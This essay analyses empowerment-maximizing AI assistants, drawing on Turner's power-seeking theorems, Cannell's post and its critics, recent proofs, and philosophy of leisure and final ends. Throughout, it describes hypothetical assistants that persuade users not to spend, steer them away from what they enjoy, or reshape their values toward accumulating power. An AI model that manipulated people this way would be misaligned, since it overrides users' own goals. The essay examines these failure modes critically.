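The preference for the trained assistant was statistically significant, but only 18 people took part, and they split 14 to 4. Participants also ranked its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, which could easily be chance. Based on the averages in the table, the trained assistant showed each person about a third as much text. People may therefore have liked it mostly because it interrupted them less, and some of them might have preferred any method that produced fewer and shorter suggestions. That result would still be useful to people who build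 coding assistants.

This assistant shows little sign of an accumulation bias because the discount factor is zero. The measure therefore covers only the programmer's next action, and the assistant has no reason to save up options for later. In the coin model, the strongest preference for waiting came from adding up scores over many periods, which this method doesn't do.

The training also limits what the assistant can suggest. Empowerment determines the length of a suggestion, but the content comes from existing programs. In these experiments, a language model wrote those programs as a stand-in for human programmers. The assistant therefore learns to continue a program in the direction it was already going. It will also write the last few lines if they are predictable, which helps the programmer finish. It never compares a finished program with an unfinished one and finds that the unfinished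 one has more possible futures.

The coding assistant avoids the problem because it does very little maximizing. This may be a sensible way to build an assistant, but it doesn't show that a stronger optimizer with a longer horizon would be safe. An assistant trained to maximize a programmer's options over the next year might well recommend writing another general-purpose library before the program they wanted to write.

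### Money, enjoyment and years

Only 38 real people took part in these experiments, 20 landing a spacecraft and 18 writing a short program. None had money to spend or save. The researchers also chose their goals, so nobody had to choose between something they wanted now and something that would be useful later.

The experiments counted landings, dishes and correct programs. They didn't measure how much people enjoyed the activities either. Participants in the coding study did say which assistant they would most enjoy using, but a person can enjoy using an assistant that takes over the part of programming they used to like.

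The tests were also short, with sessions of 15 minutes. An assistant that talked someone out of a trip every spring for ten years would have looked fine in one session, and the person might have rated it well each time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval to interactions with more potential to disempower them. It recommends studying many sessions with the same person to find effects that build up over time. Accumulation bias would probably be one of these, because advice to put off a concert can be reasonable each time even if the person ends up never going to one.

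## Does building up options serve a person's own goals?

An assistant that keeps persuading a woman to skip concerts may still be helping her. If she later spends the money she saved on something she cares about more, the assistant has served her goals without having to find out what they were.

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, makes the boldest version of this argument. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with money, health, knowledge and influence, so people with very different goals need much the same means. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Cannell infers that the further ahead people plan, the more their best plans resemble each other. An assistant could follow that common plan on someone's behalf without a detailed model of what the person values.

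The argument for building up options is strongest when a person's tastes change. Any model of her values will contain errors, and Cannell points out that these errors compound as the values drift. The 40-year-old with $60,000 can't know what she will want at 60, and neither can an assistant that has studied her carefully, but she will almost certainly have a use for money then.

In the comments under the post, Cannell also gives a formula. Let V(w_t) be the value a person puts on the state of the world at time t, P(w_t) the person's power at that time, and γ the discount factor. Cannell claims that as γ approaches 1, the plan that maximizes the sum of γ^t P(w_t) becomes roughly the same as the plan that maximizes the sum of γ^t V(w_t). A patient enough person would then lose nothing if an assistant maximized power and ignored values. Cannell does not prove the claim but refers to existing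 theorems on convergence.

### Most goals favor the junction

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known theorems of this kind. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

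A simplified example shows why options help. A traveler has to choose between two trains. One goes to a town, and the other goes to a junction with trains to three other towns. No train leaves any of the towns, so she will stay for good in the one she picks. If each town's value to her is a random number between 0 and 1, the first town is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of the other three averages 3/4.

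Any four different values can be assigned to the four towns in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value falls on a town beyond the junction. In this sense, "most" goals favor keeping options open. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the futures behind one choice include a copy of the futures behind another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

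So if an assistant knows nothing about the traveler's tastes, it should put her on the train to the junction. This is good support for the first half of Cannell's argument. The problem arises after she arrives, because all 18 travelers who chose the junction then leave it for the town they like best. They collected options in order to use one.

An empowerment-maximizing assistant would help the traveler get to the junction and then prefer that she stay on the platform. At the junction, she can wait or go to any of three towns, which gives her four possible end states, or 2 bits of empowerment. Once she is in a town, she has 0 bits.

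Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only agents that always act optimally in a world with finitely many states. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents accumulate resources.

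The general result about options also requires the two sets of futures to be symmetric in a way that few environments allow. A second theorem covers many more environments, but it assumes an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent ignores any reward it gets only once, because a single good evening doesn't change an average over endless time. Cannell's formula pushes the discount factor toward the same limit. The convergence therefore covers the most environments when the agent gives no weight to concerts, trips and other one-time experiences.

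Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that people often conflate: that certain things would help with many goals, and that agents will pursue those things. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank for it, out of concern for other people and the law. The paper is about whether AI systems will seize power, but the distinction also matters for assistance. Savings would help the woman with many of her goals, but she might still refuse to give up every concert to save money.

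Thorstad also objects that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of those values. This objection is weaker against an assistant that doesn't know the traveler's tastes, because it has to consider all the tastes she might have. The objection still partly applies because human tastes are not random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. If nine visitors in ten come for the beach in the single town, an assistant that counts all 24 orders equally will send most people the wrong way.

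### Rivers and the ocean

In a comment on Cannell's post, Charlie Steiner compares changing values to water running downhill. Some water runs into a nearby pond, and some joins a river to the ocean. Steiner objects to the ocean because too many rivers lead to it, so being there means forgetting where you started.

Steiner thinks an assistant that maximizes a person's power would be indifferent to what the power is for. It would also have a reason to oppose the person's projects, because they use up power: "In fact it's against me doing those things." The best outcome for such an assistant would be a person who had come to want power as an end in itself, and it would lead both kind people and sadists toward that outcome.

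In the coin model, an assistant that talked the woman out of liking music would gain 4.3 bits over the seven periods, because she would skip her four early concerts.

Steven Byrnes agrees with Steiner and compares two cases. In the first, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and on Tuesday gives them to a person to use for the rest of their life. In the second, the AI spends Monday making the person hungrier for power, and from Tuesday on the person gathers more resources. Byrnes considers the first case good and the second bad, but he doesn't see how the empowerment formula would treat them differently. If both cases lead to the same reachable states, it can't, because the formula doesn't account for how those states became reachable.

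A third commenter mentions tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Having fewer options for a while is part of what these people chose. The commenter argues that at some point people want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences.

### What Cannell concedes

Cannell almost immediately concedes the point about saving, writing that "long-termism favors saving/investing over spending." Asked about the submarine, Cannell adds the example of a $100 meal and agrees that an assistant maximizing only empowerment would always choose the long-term option over the meal. Cannell counts some spending, such as a night out with friends, as converting one kind of power into another. But a good meal eaten alone at home is a loss by this measure, which is why the title includes the word "almost."

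Cannell maintains that an assistant maximizing someone's long-term empowerment "has no incentive to change your long term utility function." In reply to the Monday example, Cannell says that an AI smarter than people could make money for them more effectively than it could make them better at earning it.

That may well be true of earning, but it doesn't deal with spending. Unless the woman has more money than she could use within the horizon, she scores higher if she keeps it, however good the AI is at making more. Cannell is right that a change of goals doesn't by itself increase the assistant's reward, but it does when the new goals lead to less spending.

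Cannell accepts that the assistant might have a reason to make people more patient, but treats this as a small matter compared with replacing their values. For someone who wants a year of travel, though, endless patience would mean never taking the trip. Cannell is also less firm in the post than in the comments about whether such an AI would try to change people's brains or values. In the post, Cannell answers "yes and no," and expects that the AI could easily use clever words to steer people toward greater future empowerment.

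Steiner replies that the assistant would try to erase the effect of a person's goals on the world, whether or not it changed the goals themselves. Cannell answers that an assistant trying to empower someone would also give them power over itself.

Counting the assistant's own refusals when measuring empowerment is a good answer to the fear of being locked out of one's savings. In the coin model, if the assistant blocked every purchase, the woman could only end up with seven coins, and a single possible end state means 0 bits of empowerment. An assistant that counted its refusals would therefore have to leave her free to spend. But it would score highest if she were free to spend and never wanted to, so there is more danger of it persuading her not to spend than of it stopping her.

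Cannell would have the assistant learn what people value in the short term and act on that, and use empowerment for the long term. Cannell expects near-term wishes to be much easier to model than distant ones. This is plausible for the $100 meal, since an assistant could learn a lot from a few months of restaurant bills.

The difficulty is that many consummatory goals are long-term. The woman might save for Patagonia for twenty years, and as with the violin, Cannell's argument works well until the day she buys the ticket. To help her then, the assistant needs to know that she was saving for this trip, and to give that more weight than the options she is about to lose.

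So empowerment is still a reasonable guide to preparing for distant or unknown goals. But the concession greatly weakens the claim that an assistant can do without a detailed model of what people value, because the assistant would need one to tell when to stop preparing.

The disagreement is also partly about how long people live. Cannell opens the post by asking what readers would like to become in a thousand years, but grants in the comments that death limits how patient a person can be. Someone with a thousand years left loses little by putting off a trip for ten years, while a 75-year-old who does the same may never get to take it.

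### A theorem that links empowerment to reward

The debate so far has relied on examples. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a proof that under certain conditions, more effective empowerment does guarantee more of what people want:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the person's effective empowerment, summed over time with discounting. J is the average reward the person obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, across all the goals they might have. The coefficient β describes how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. The inequality applies when the discount factor is close enough to 1, so it concerns long horizons.

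For a person with β equal to e, the inequality reduces to J ≥ √E. Empowerment of 0.04 then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.2, and empowerment of 0.09 guarantees at least 0.3. These are only minimums, so the average reward need not rise with empowerment. It could fall from 0.6 to 0.4 as empowerment rose from 0.04 to 0.09.

The proof assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely, so the person is as likely to care about one state as about any other.

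An assistant that expects every state of the world to be equally valuable can fail people whose happiness depends on a few experiences. Suppose the world has 1,000 states, and a woman cares only about the ten in which she hears her favorite quartet. The assistant expects those ten states to hold 1% of the total value. If it can open up 100 other states by closing off those ten, it expects a net gain of 9% of the total value, even though the woman would lose everything she cares about.

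According to the paper, the argument could work for other distributions of reward with a correction that favors the states people are more likely to value. But someone would have to find out which states those are.

The proof's other assumption is that the person can reach any state given unlimited time. The woman can then always get back to where she was, so what she does today has no lasting effect, and her far future settles into a pattern that depends only on her goals and habits. Today's action can still help predict that future, but only because both reflect what she wants. For example, someone who takes the bus to a concert hall tonight will probably still be going to concerts next year. The proof uses this link to get from empowerment to goals, and from goals to reward.

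That step of the proof fails when a person spends money she can't replace. The paper states the condition only for the starting state, and a woman who starts with seven coins meets it because she can reach every smaller number of coins. But the proof also requires that she can return to her earlier amounts, and she can't. If the state also records which concerts she has heard, each ticket she buys permanently changes the distant future, whatever her goals are.

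The inequality itself can then fail, as this calculation illustrates, though it is not a published result. Suppose the woman has one coin to spend on either jazz or chamber music, and her choice stays on her record forever. Averaged over the goals she might have, she picks each half the time. Her action therefore carries 1 bit of information about the distant future, or 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the proof, and the square root of 0.69 is 0.83. J can't exceed 1, so if her β is 1, the other side of the inequality is at most 1/e, or 0.37. The theorem requires the first side to be no greater than the second, so it fails in this case.

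With β equal to 1, she chooses only a little better than chance. Her choice has a large and lasting effect, so her empowerment is high, but she often picks the concert she would have liked less. Because she can't try again, the effects of a bad choice don't fade, and high empowerment no longer guarantees that she gets anything she wants.

### Four concert halls and seven light switches

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a chain of inequalities that shows what empowerment can and can't guarantee:

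attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realized influence ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here covers whole paths instead of end states. Realized influence is the information a person's actions actually carry while they pursue their goals. Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happened. The attainment floor depends on the person's chances of reaching each candidate goal if they tried, and it rises as those chances improve.

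If people reliably achieve their goals, an observer can tell from the results what those goals were. A person's goal affects events only through the person's actions, so an observer can't learn more about the goal from events than the actions convey. The amount the actions do convey can't exceed the most they could convey.

If a person can reach all of their candidate goals, their empowerment can't be low, but it can be high even when they can reach none of them. A person's choice can also reveal their goal without achieving it. For example, if someone swaps the signs on the doors to two concerts, an observer who knows about the swap can tell which concert a woman wanted from the door she chooses, but she always hears the other one.

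Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct worlds in which this gap is as large as one likes. Their small example has four goals, seven switches and three steps. If the goals are concert halls, the woman stands in a lobby with doors to four halls and a panel of seven light switches. An assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both. Once she enters a hall, she stays there.

If the switches work, she can flip any one of the seven or wait, which gives eight choices at each step. Over three steps, that makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. If the doors work, she can enter one of four halls at the first, second or third step, or stay in the lobby throughout. That makes 13 sequences, or about 3.70 bits.

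| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| **Empowerment** | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| **Realized influence** | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| **Goal revelation** | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| **Attainment floor** | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| **Chance of reaching the hall she wants** | 0% | 100% |

An assistant that maximizes empowerment turns on the switches, and she hears no music. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

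About three fifths of the 5.3-bit gap comes from the penalty on settling down, because the door closes behind her when she enters a hall. If she could leave a hall and try another at every step, she would have five choices each time and 125 possible sequences, or 6.97 bits. Flipping a switch carries no such penalty, because she can always flip it back. Given five steps, even a single switch would allow more sequences than the four halls, 32 compared with 21.

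The seven switches also score higher under the original measure, which counts only possible end states. After three steps, the panel can be in any of 64 patterns (6 bits), while the woman can be in any of only five places (2.32 bits).

Many people have something like the lobby's panel in real life. A brokerage account with hundreds of funds lets its owner move money among them every day and move it back, and each mix of funds is a different state. A year of travel is more like entering a hall. An assistant that measures empowerment by counting states could score endlessly rearranging the woman's savings higher than anything she might buy with them.

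Thorstad uses a similar example to criticize arguments that count states. "Dreamland" is a network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are much alike and value them similarly. A designer could likewise tell an assistant to ignore the light switches, but only after deciding that the woman cares about music and not about the lighting.

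How often empowerment and goal revelation disagree depends on how much of what people can change matters to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. In 57.8% of them, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. They compare this to a coin flip, but two unrelated measures would agree only about 2% of the time, so empowerment did fairly well. However, the simulation favored empowerment because every outcome was something a person might want.

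Effective empowerment does better in the lobby as long as the woman keeps trying the doors. Her realized influence is zero when only the switches work and 2 bits when the doors work, so an assistant maximizing realized influence would open the doors. But people adapt to what is available. If she gave up on the doors and flipped switches at random to pass the time, her realized influence could rise to 9 bits, and the assistant would have a reason to leave the doors locked.

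## What about goals that are both means and ends?

The woman in the lobby wanted only music, so the light switches were no use to her. Most goals are less clear-cut. People study, see friends and look after their health partly because they like to and partly because it helps them later. If most enjoyable things also add options, an assistant that increases people's options will also bring them a lot of enjoyment. Accumulation bias would then matter only in unusual cases, such as when someone wants to spend everything on concerts.

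### Plato's three kinds of goods

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon, who is arguing with Socrates about whether justice benefits the just person, sorts goods into three kinds. People want some goods only for their own sake, such as "harmless pleasures from which nothing comes other than rejoicing" (trans. Anderson, 2019). They want others, such as knowledge, sight and health, both for their own sake and for their results. They want physical training, medical treatment and ways of making money only for the results. A translation in the University of Notre Dame's *Why Be Good?* calls this last group "onerous, but beneficial." Socrates considers goods wanted for both reasons the best, and includes justice among them.

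An empowerment score ranks these goods differently. It gives full credit to money-making and none to harmless pleasures. Health and knowledge count only for their results, so a year of good health raises the score because of what the person could do with it, not because they feel well.

Many people enjoy physical training, which Glaucon puts among the disagreeable goods. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) describes waking up and wanting to run two miles. A runner might want this for the sake of being out running, for health, or for both. Someone who only wants exercise could use a stationary bicycle instead, and might prefer it if it were easier on the knees. The bicycle would not satisfy someone who wants to be out running. An assistant that scores options would recommend the bicycle to both people if cycling kept their knees working longer.

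### The frying pan and the pen

An assistant could protect mixed goods by measuring the useful part and leaving the enjoyable part to the person. The two parts are hard to separate, though, because they can depend on each other.

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983), Korsgaard argues that philosophers often treat two questions as one. The first is whether people value a thing as an end (final value) or as a means (instrumental value). The second is whether its value comes from the thing itself (intrinsic value) or from its relations to other things (extrinsic value). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enameled frying pan. Its owner values the pan for its own sake, but only if it is useful, and the pan has no separate, useless part for the owner to enjoy.

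This partly favors the assistant. If the woman is learning Portuguese for the love of it, she will probably enjoy it more with someone to speak it with. An assistant that finds her a conversation partner adds to both her options and her enjoyment.

The same encyclopedia entry mentions the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake. If so, its value comes from its history, and an identical pen from the same shop would lack that value. The value of an old friend comes from history too. If the woman's oldest friend were replaced by a stranger who gave her the same help and invitations, her options would be the same, so an empowerment score would not change, but she would have lost her friend.

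### Dewey's walker and the ditch

John Dewey thought that means and ends could not be judged separately, because people find out what an end is worth by working out what it takes to reach it and what it will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The walker could cross on a log but has bad balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. After thinking about how to get across and what would happen next, the walker wants to go to the lake less.

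An assistant that knows about consequences would be useful here. The woman planning a year of travel should know how much of her savings will be left afterwards, and she might decide to go for six months instead. But Dewey's argument also implies that enjoying the means makes the whole plan more valuable to people, and an empowerment score leaves this out.

In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey describes a man who enjoys talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating, reading and earning money. He has no reason to rank these until they conflict, and then the right choice depends on his situation. He will probably choose music if he is well fed and rarely hears it, but he will choose food if he is starving or has had enough music for now. An empowerment-maximizing assistant could recognize that the man is starving, because a starving man will soon be able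 to do very little, but it would have more trouble recognizing that he has had enough music.

Although Dewey's view is sometimes called a continuum of means and ends, it allows for ends that are not just means to something further. In the same chapter, Dewey writes that "some goods are not good for anything; they are just goods." Asking what each thing is good for must eventually lead to something good in itself, or nothing would be worth having.

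The philosopher Monroe Beardsley held that all value is extrinsic, a position that would suit the assistant better. He argued that even if something had intrinsic value, nobody could know that it did, so its intrinsic value could play no part in anyone's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this leaves open whether anything has intrinsic value, and adds that a thing can have both intrinsic and extrinsic value. A dinner with friends may well lead to something else, but it doesn't follow that the dinner is valuable only for what it leads to.

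### Is a night out an investment?

This is the main problem with Cannell's reply that most apparent spending, such as a night out with friends, is really conversion. Cannell says the same of the submarine trip, which gives the tourist knowledge and a good story to share.

The reply works well for health. Money spent on physiotherapy can give someone years of being able to walk, which is both pleasant and useful. The reply also works for many skills, and it is a fair correction to the coin model, in which a concert has no lasting benefit.

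Friendship is a harder case. Suppose the woman has seven coins and a horizon long enough to spend them all, so she starts with 3 bits of empowerment. Dinner with an old friend costs one coin. If the friend later lends her a spare room that saves her a coin, she is back to seven and has lost no empowerment, as Cannell says. If the friend is about to move abroad and will never be able to help her, she is left with six coins, or 2.81 bits. The assistant would count this farewell dinner as a loss, although it may matter more to her than any other dinner.

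Suppose she could spend the same evening with a recruiter who would send her work worth three coins. She would end up with nine coins, or 3.32 bits. The assistant would recommend the recruiter over the friend even if the friend did lend her the room. So even if dinner with a friend makes up for its cost, the assistant will recommend it only if it leaves her with more empowerment than anything else she could do that evening.

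Steiner makes a similar point in the argument with Cannell, using a theory of Jürgen Schmidhuber's that ties beauty to how far people can compress what they perceive. Music is compressible, but an AI that tried to make the most compressible thing possible would not make music. Similarly, friends give people power, but someone who tried to get as much power as possible would not end up with the friends most people have. The conversion reply shows that many enjoyable things add options, but it would need to show that the best way to add options is also enjoyable.

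The submarine trip has the same weakness. If the trip is valuable for the story, the assistant could suggest a shorter and cheaper dive that would make nearly as good a story.

### Two evening courses

Learning is probably the most favorable case for the assistant, since most courses leave a person with something useful. Suppose the woman has time for one evening course, either bookkeeping or Portuguese. Each has 12 classes and costs three of her seven coins. Bookkeeping later earns her 11 coins, and Portuguese earns her three from occasional translation. The assistant scores what she has afterwards, over a horizon long enough for her to spend it all.

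She scores the choice in concerts, and each coin will buy her one. She enjoys a Portuguese class as much as a concert, and she neither likes nor dislikes bookkeeping. These numbers are an illustration, not a published result.

| | Coins afterwards | Empowerment | Value to her, in concerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bookkeeping** | 7 − 3 + 11 = 15 | 4 bits | 15 |
| **Portuguese** | 7 − 3 + 3 = 7 | 3 bits | 7 + 12 = 19 |
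| **Neither** | 7 | 3 bits | 7 |

The assistant recommends bookkeeping, but she would be better off with Portuguese. If each Portuguese class were worth less than two thirds of a concert to her, bookkeeping would be the better choice. The assistant would then be right only by luck, because its advice doesn't depend on how much she enjoys the classes.

The assistant is also indifferent between the Portuguese course and staying at home, although she values the course as much as 12 concerts. It is indifferent only because the translation work covers the fee. If that work paid two coins instead of three, she would end up with six coins and 2.81 bits, and the assistant would tell her not to enroll.

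A defender of empowerment could reasonably object that knowing Portuguese is itself an option, and that a better list of states would include the people she can talk to. Including them would raise the score for Portuguese, but it would raise the score for Spanish more, because more people speak it. She wants to learn Portuguese, perhaps because she loves the songs, and the longer list still doesn't account for that. The same goes for a degree in a subject she loves when another subject leads to more jobs.

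### Enjoyment helps people finish

So far the example assumes that she finishes whichever course she starts. There is good evidence that this depends partly on enjoyment.

In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025) recruited 2,000 American adults who had made New Year's resolutions and surveyed them again three times over the year. About 40% of the resolutions concerned physical health and 17% concerned money. Participants separately rated how enjoyable and engaging their resolution was to pursue and how useful and important it was.

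At the start, participants rated their resolutions higher for usefulness (6.27 out of 7) than for enjoyment (5.41). But enjoyment better predicted who kept going. In all three intervals, people who enjoyed pursuing their resolution more at one survey reported more success at the next, about four months later. Usefulness at the start did not significantly predict success by the first follow-up.

The comparison is slightly biased against usefulness, because nearly everyone rated their resolution as very useful, and a rating that hardly varies can't predict much. The participants also judged their own success, and only 577 of them completed all four surveys. But Woolley and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted people's steps over two weeks. In an experiment, people used a health app more over 24 hours when the researchers increased their intrinsic motivation, although the effect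 was smaller than expected. Using an app for a day is very different from earning a degree, but the result suggests that enjoyment causes some of the persistence.

Earlier research supports this. Chicago Booth's *Want your New Year's Resolution to stick?* describes five studies by Woolley and Fishbach on resolutions, studying, exercise and eating vegetables. In all five, immediate rewards were more strongly linked to persistence than delayed ones. Freethink's *Focus on right now, not the distant future, to stay motivated* reports an experiment in which gymgoers chose from a list of similarly difficult weightlifting routines. Those told to pick a fun routine did more repetitions than those told to pick the one most useful for their long-term fitness.

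This is awkward for an assistant that recommends whatever is most useful, since people may then do less of what it recommends. Dewey similarly expected that a school subject students had never enjoyed for itself, whether arithmetic or poetry, would be "handicapped" when they needed it for something else.

An empowerment-maximizing assistant could take some of this into account. While the woman is enrolled in bookkeeping, her potential empowerment includes everything she could do with the certificate, because she could finish the course however much she dreads it. But an assistant that adds up her later scores has to predict whether she will finish. If she drops out, she is left with four coins and 2.32 bits of empowerment. If she is certain to finish Portuguese, the assistant should recommend Portuguese whenever her chance of finishing bookkeeping is below about 40%.

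The assistant would then consider her enjoyment when advising her, but only because it helps keep her in class. It would also have a reason to make bookkeeping more fun, perhaps by finding her a friend to study with, which would benefit her, but only until more fun stopped making her more likely to finish. If she was going to finish anyway, because she is conscientious and needs the money, the assistant would have no reason to care whether she was miserable for 12 evenings.

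### The usefulness of having ends

Harry Frankfurt's work suggests a more general defense of the assistant. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Frankfurt imagines a person who wants everything only as a means to something else. This could keep the person busy but not fully satisfy them, because "it would provide no sense of genuine achievement." In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009), he argues that final ends, the things one cares about for their own sake, are useful because people need something to work toward. If so, an assistant that aims to make people effective should also aim for them to have final ends.

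Schmidtz explains how someone could adopt a final end for a practical reason. In his example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on something. She chooses surgery in order to have a career, and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls the wish to settle on a goal a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery. Similarly, someone might learn to love writing because it would help them get an academic job, and still want to write after retiring.

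So an assistant could have good reason to help people find things to love, but it would be much less helpful once they had found them. Suppose Kate has eight careers open to her, and training for one closes off the rest. If she settles on surgery, her empowerment score falls from 3 bits to 0, at least until the training gives her new options, even though she wanted to settle.

The assistant would also prefer some loves to others, since a love of programming gives a person more options than a love of medieval history. But according to Frankfurt, people cannot start or stop loving something just by deciding to. Caring about something also includes wanting to go on caring about it, so people who notice their interest fading often try to revive it. An assistant that let the woman's interest in Portuguese fade because bookkeeping pays better would be working against something she wants.

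### Points at the concert hall

People could also make the assistant's mistake themselves. Suppose a concert hall gives its audience points that they can exchange for drinks. The woman is choosing between a jazz concert that earns 10 points and a chamber concert that earns 20. She prefers jazz and doesn't want a drink, but she might still pick the chamber concert because it earns more points.

An assistant that showed people their empowerment scores would run the same risk. A woman who would have chosen Portuguese might choose bookkeeping once she sees that it scores 4 bits and Portuguese scores 3. Her agreement with the advice would then be weak evidence that it suits her, because she may have agreed only because of the higher score.

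Mixed goods therefore reduce the accumulation worry but don't remove it. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would let people learn, make friends and exercise, since these usually add options, but it would steer them toward the versions that add the most, such as the language with more speakers, the friend with better contacts, or cycling instead of running. This bias is milder than a refusal to let anyone spend money but harder to notice, because the woman who asked about Portuguese and ended up in business Spanish would still be learning a language and would probably enjoy some of it.

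## Can a count of options register leisure and play?

A Portuguese class at least leaves the woman with some Portuguese. If she spends Saturday afternoon playing cards with a neighbor, the world afterward is almost exactly as it was before. Empowerment measures what she can do from now on, and the game hasn't changed that.

Unlike a concert ticket, the card game doesn't lower her score. With seven coins and a horizon long enough to spend them, she has 3 bits both before and after the game. But suppose, again as an illustration, that four hours of odd jobs would have earned her four coins. She would then have 11 coins, which give 12 end states and 3.58 bits. An assistant that only tried to avoid reducing her options would not object to the cards, but one that maximizes her options would count the afternoon as 0.58 bits worse than it could have been. It would also count any other free afternoon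 as worse if there was useful work to do.

### What work is for

Aristotle thought that people work in order to have leisure. Drawing on an essay by Stephen Kidd, Pollard (2021) explains in *Moritz Schlick on the value of play* that Aristotle distinguished leisure from play. Play is a kind of rest that people need so they can go back to work. Leisure is the purpose of both work and rest, and Aristotle associated it with contemplation. Music can be either play or leisure, depending on why someone takes it up.

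An empowerment-maximizing assistant could value music as rest, since a rested person gets more done, but it would assign no value to music as an end in itself, even if the person had worked all week to have time for it.

Moritz Schlick, a leading logical positivist, used the word "play" for something closer to Aristotle's leisure. In a 1927 essay on the meaning of life, he argued that merely staying alive has no value, so a life needs some content. Work fills most people's days, but its purpose is to keep them alive, and its products mostly serve more work. To get out of this circle, people need activities that "carry their own purpose and value within them," which Schlick called play.

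The circle fairly describes a life spent gathering options that are good only for gathering more. In 1930, Bertrand Russell similarly criticized people who think the present matters only for what it will bring. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* quotes his argument that a life can't be worth anything as a whole "unless there is value in the parts."

Schlick's own position is more extreme. The encyclopedia points out that on this view a child who dies at ten has probably had a life full of meaning, because childhood is mostly play. Many people would say that such a life was missing a great deal. But the objection to the assistant requires only that play be a substantial part of a good life.

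Schlick also thought that work could become play if someone would gladly do it even with nothing to show for it. Pollard's example is Rico Medellin, a factory worker described by the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. Medellin had 43 seconds to do the same operation on each unit, almost 600 times a day. He treated it as an athlete treats an event, and after five years his best daily average was 28 seconds per unit. Pollard concludes that play is a state of the person rather than a particular set of activities. If so, an assistant can't tell who is playing from a list of activities. A bored worker at the next station with the same speed and wages would have as much empowerment as Medellin.

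The philosopher Kieran Setiya's *Midlife* (2017) helps explain why results are a poor guide here. Some activities, such as walking home or writing a report, aim at a point where they are finished. Others, such as going for a walk, listening to music or spending time with friends, have no point of completion, although a person can stop doing them. Setiya argues that a life made up only of projects is partly self-defeating, because each success ends something that gave the life meaning.

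Someone out for a walk is already doing everything she set out to do, so a measure based on where she ends up will capture very little of what the walk is for. The word "consummatory" is also an awkward fit, because a walk is an end in itself but has no point at which its purpose is completed.

### Choosing the harder way

Games raise a further problem, because players deliberately make things difficult for themselves. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." The player aims at some state of affairs, such as a ball being in a hole, but the rules forbid the most efficient ways of bringing it about, such as carrying the ball there. The player accepts these rules because they make the activity possible.

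The University of Louisville's *Discovering the Meaning of Life* describes how the philosopher Avery Kolers builds on Suits. Getting a small ball into a hole 300 yards away has value only because people decide to play, but it matters a lot to them while they play.

Even an assistant that tries to infer what people want might see a golfer aiming at the hole and drop the ball in for her. But it could learn from her reaction that she wanted to play by the rules. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has no reason to learn this, because its objective doesn't include what she wants.

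Suppose the woman puts a knight on the corner square of an empty chessboard. She can leave it there or move it to any of the other 63 squares, which makes 64 outcomes, or 6 bits. If she follows the rules of chess, she can move it to only two squares, or 1 bit. Potential empowerment is the same in both cases because she could always break the rules, so it gives the assistant no reason to help her play chess. Effective empowerment depends on what she actually does. It could be as high as 6 bits while she moves the piece around at random, but it is at most 1 bit once she starts to play, which gives the assistant a reason to discourage her from playing.

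Goal-attainment power would be a poor measure of help with golf. If "the ball is in the hole" is on the list of goals, an assistant would score well by carrying the ball there, because that is quicker and more reliable than hitting it. A designer could change the goal to "the ball is in the hole according to the rules," but the assistant would then have a reason to make the hole much wider, which would also ruin the game.

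Suits also uses games to argue about what people save for. In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper plays all summer while the ants store food, and in winter it starves. Suits's Grasshopper defends its way of life by imagining a Utopia in which machines meet every need. Nobody there has to do anything for the sake of something else. The Grasshopper concludes that people would spend their time playing games, so ants who finished preparing would have to live like grasshoppers.

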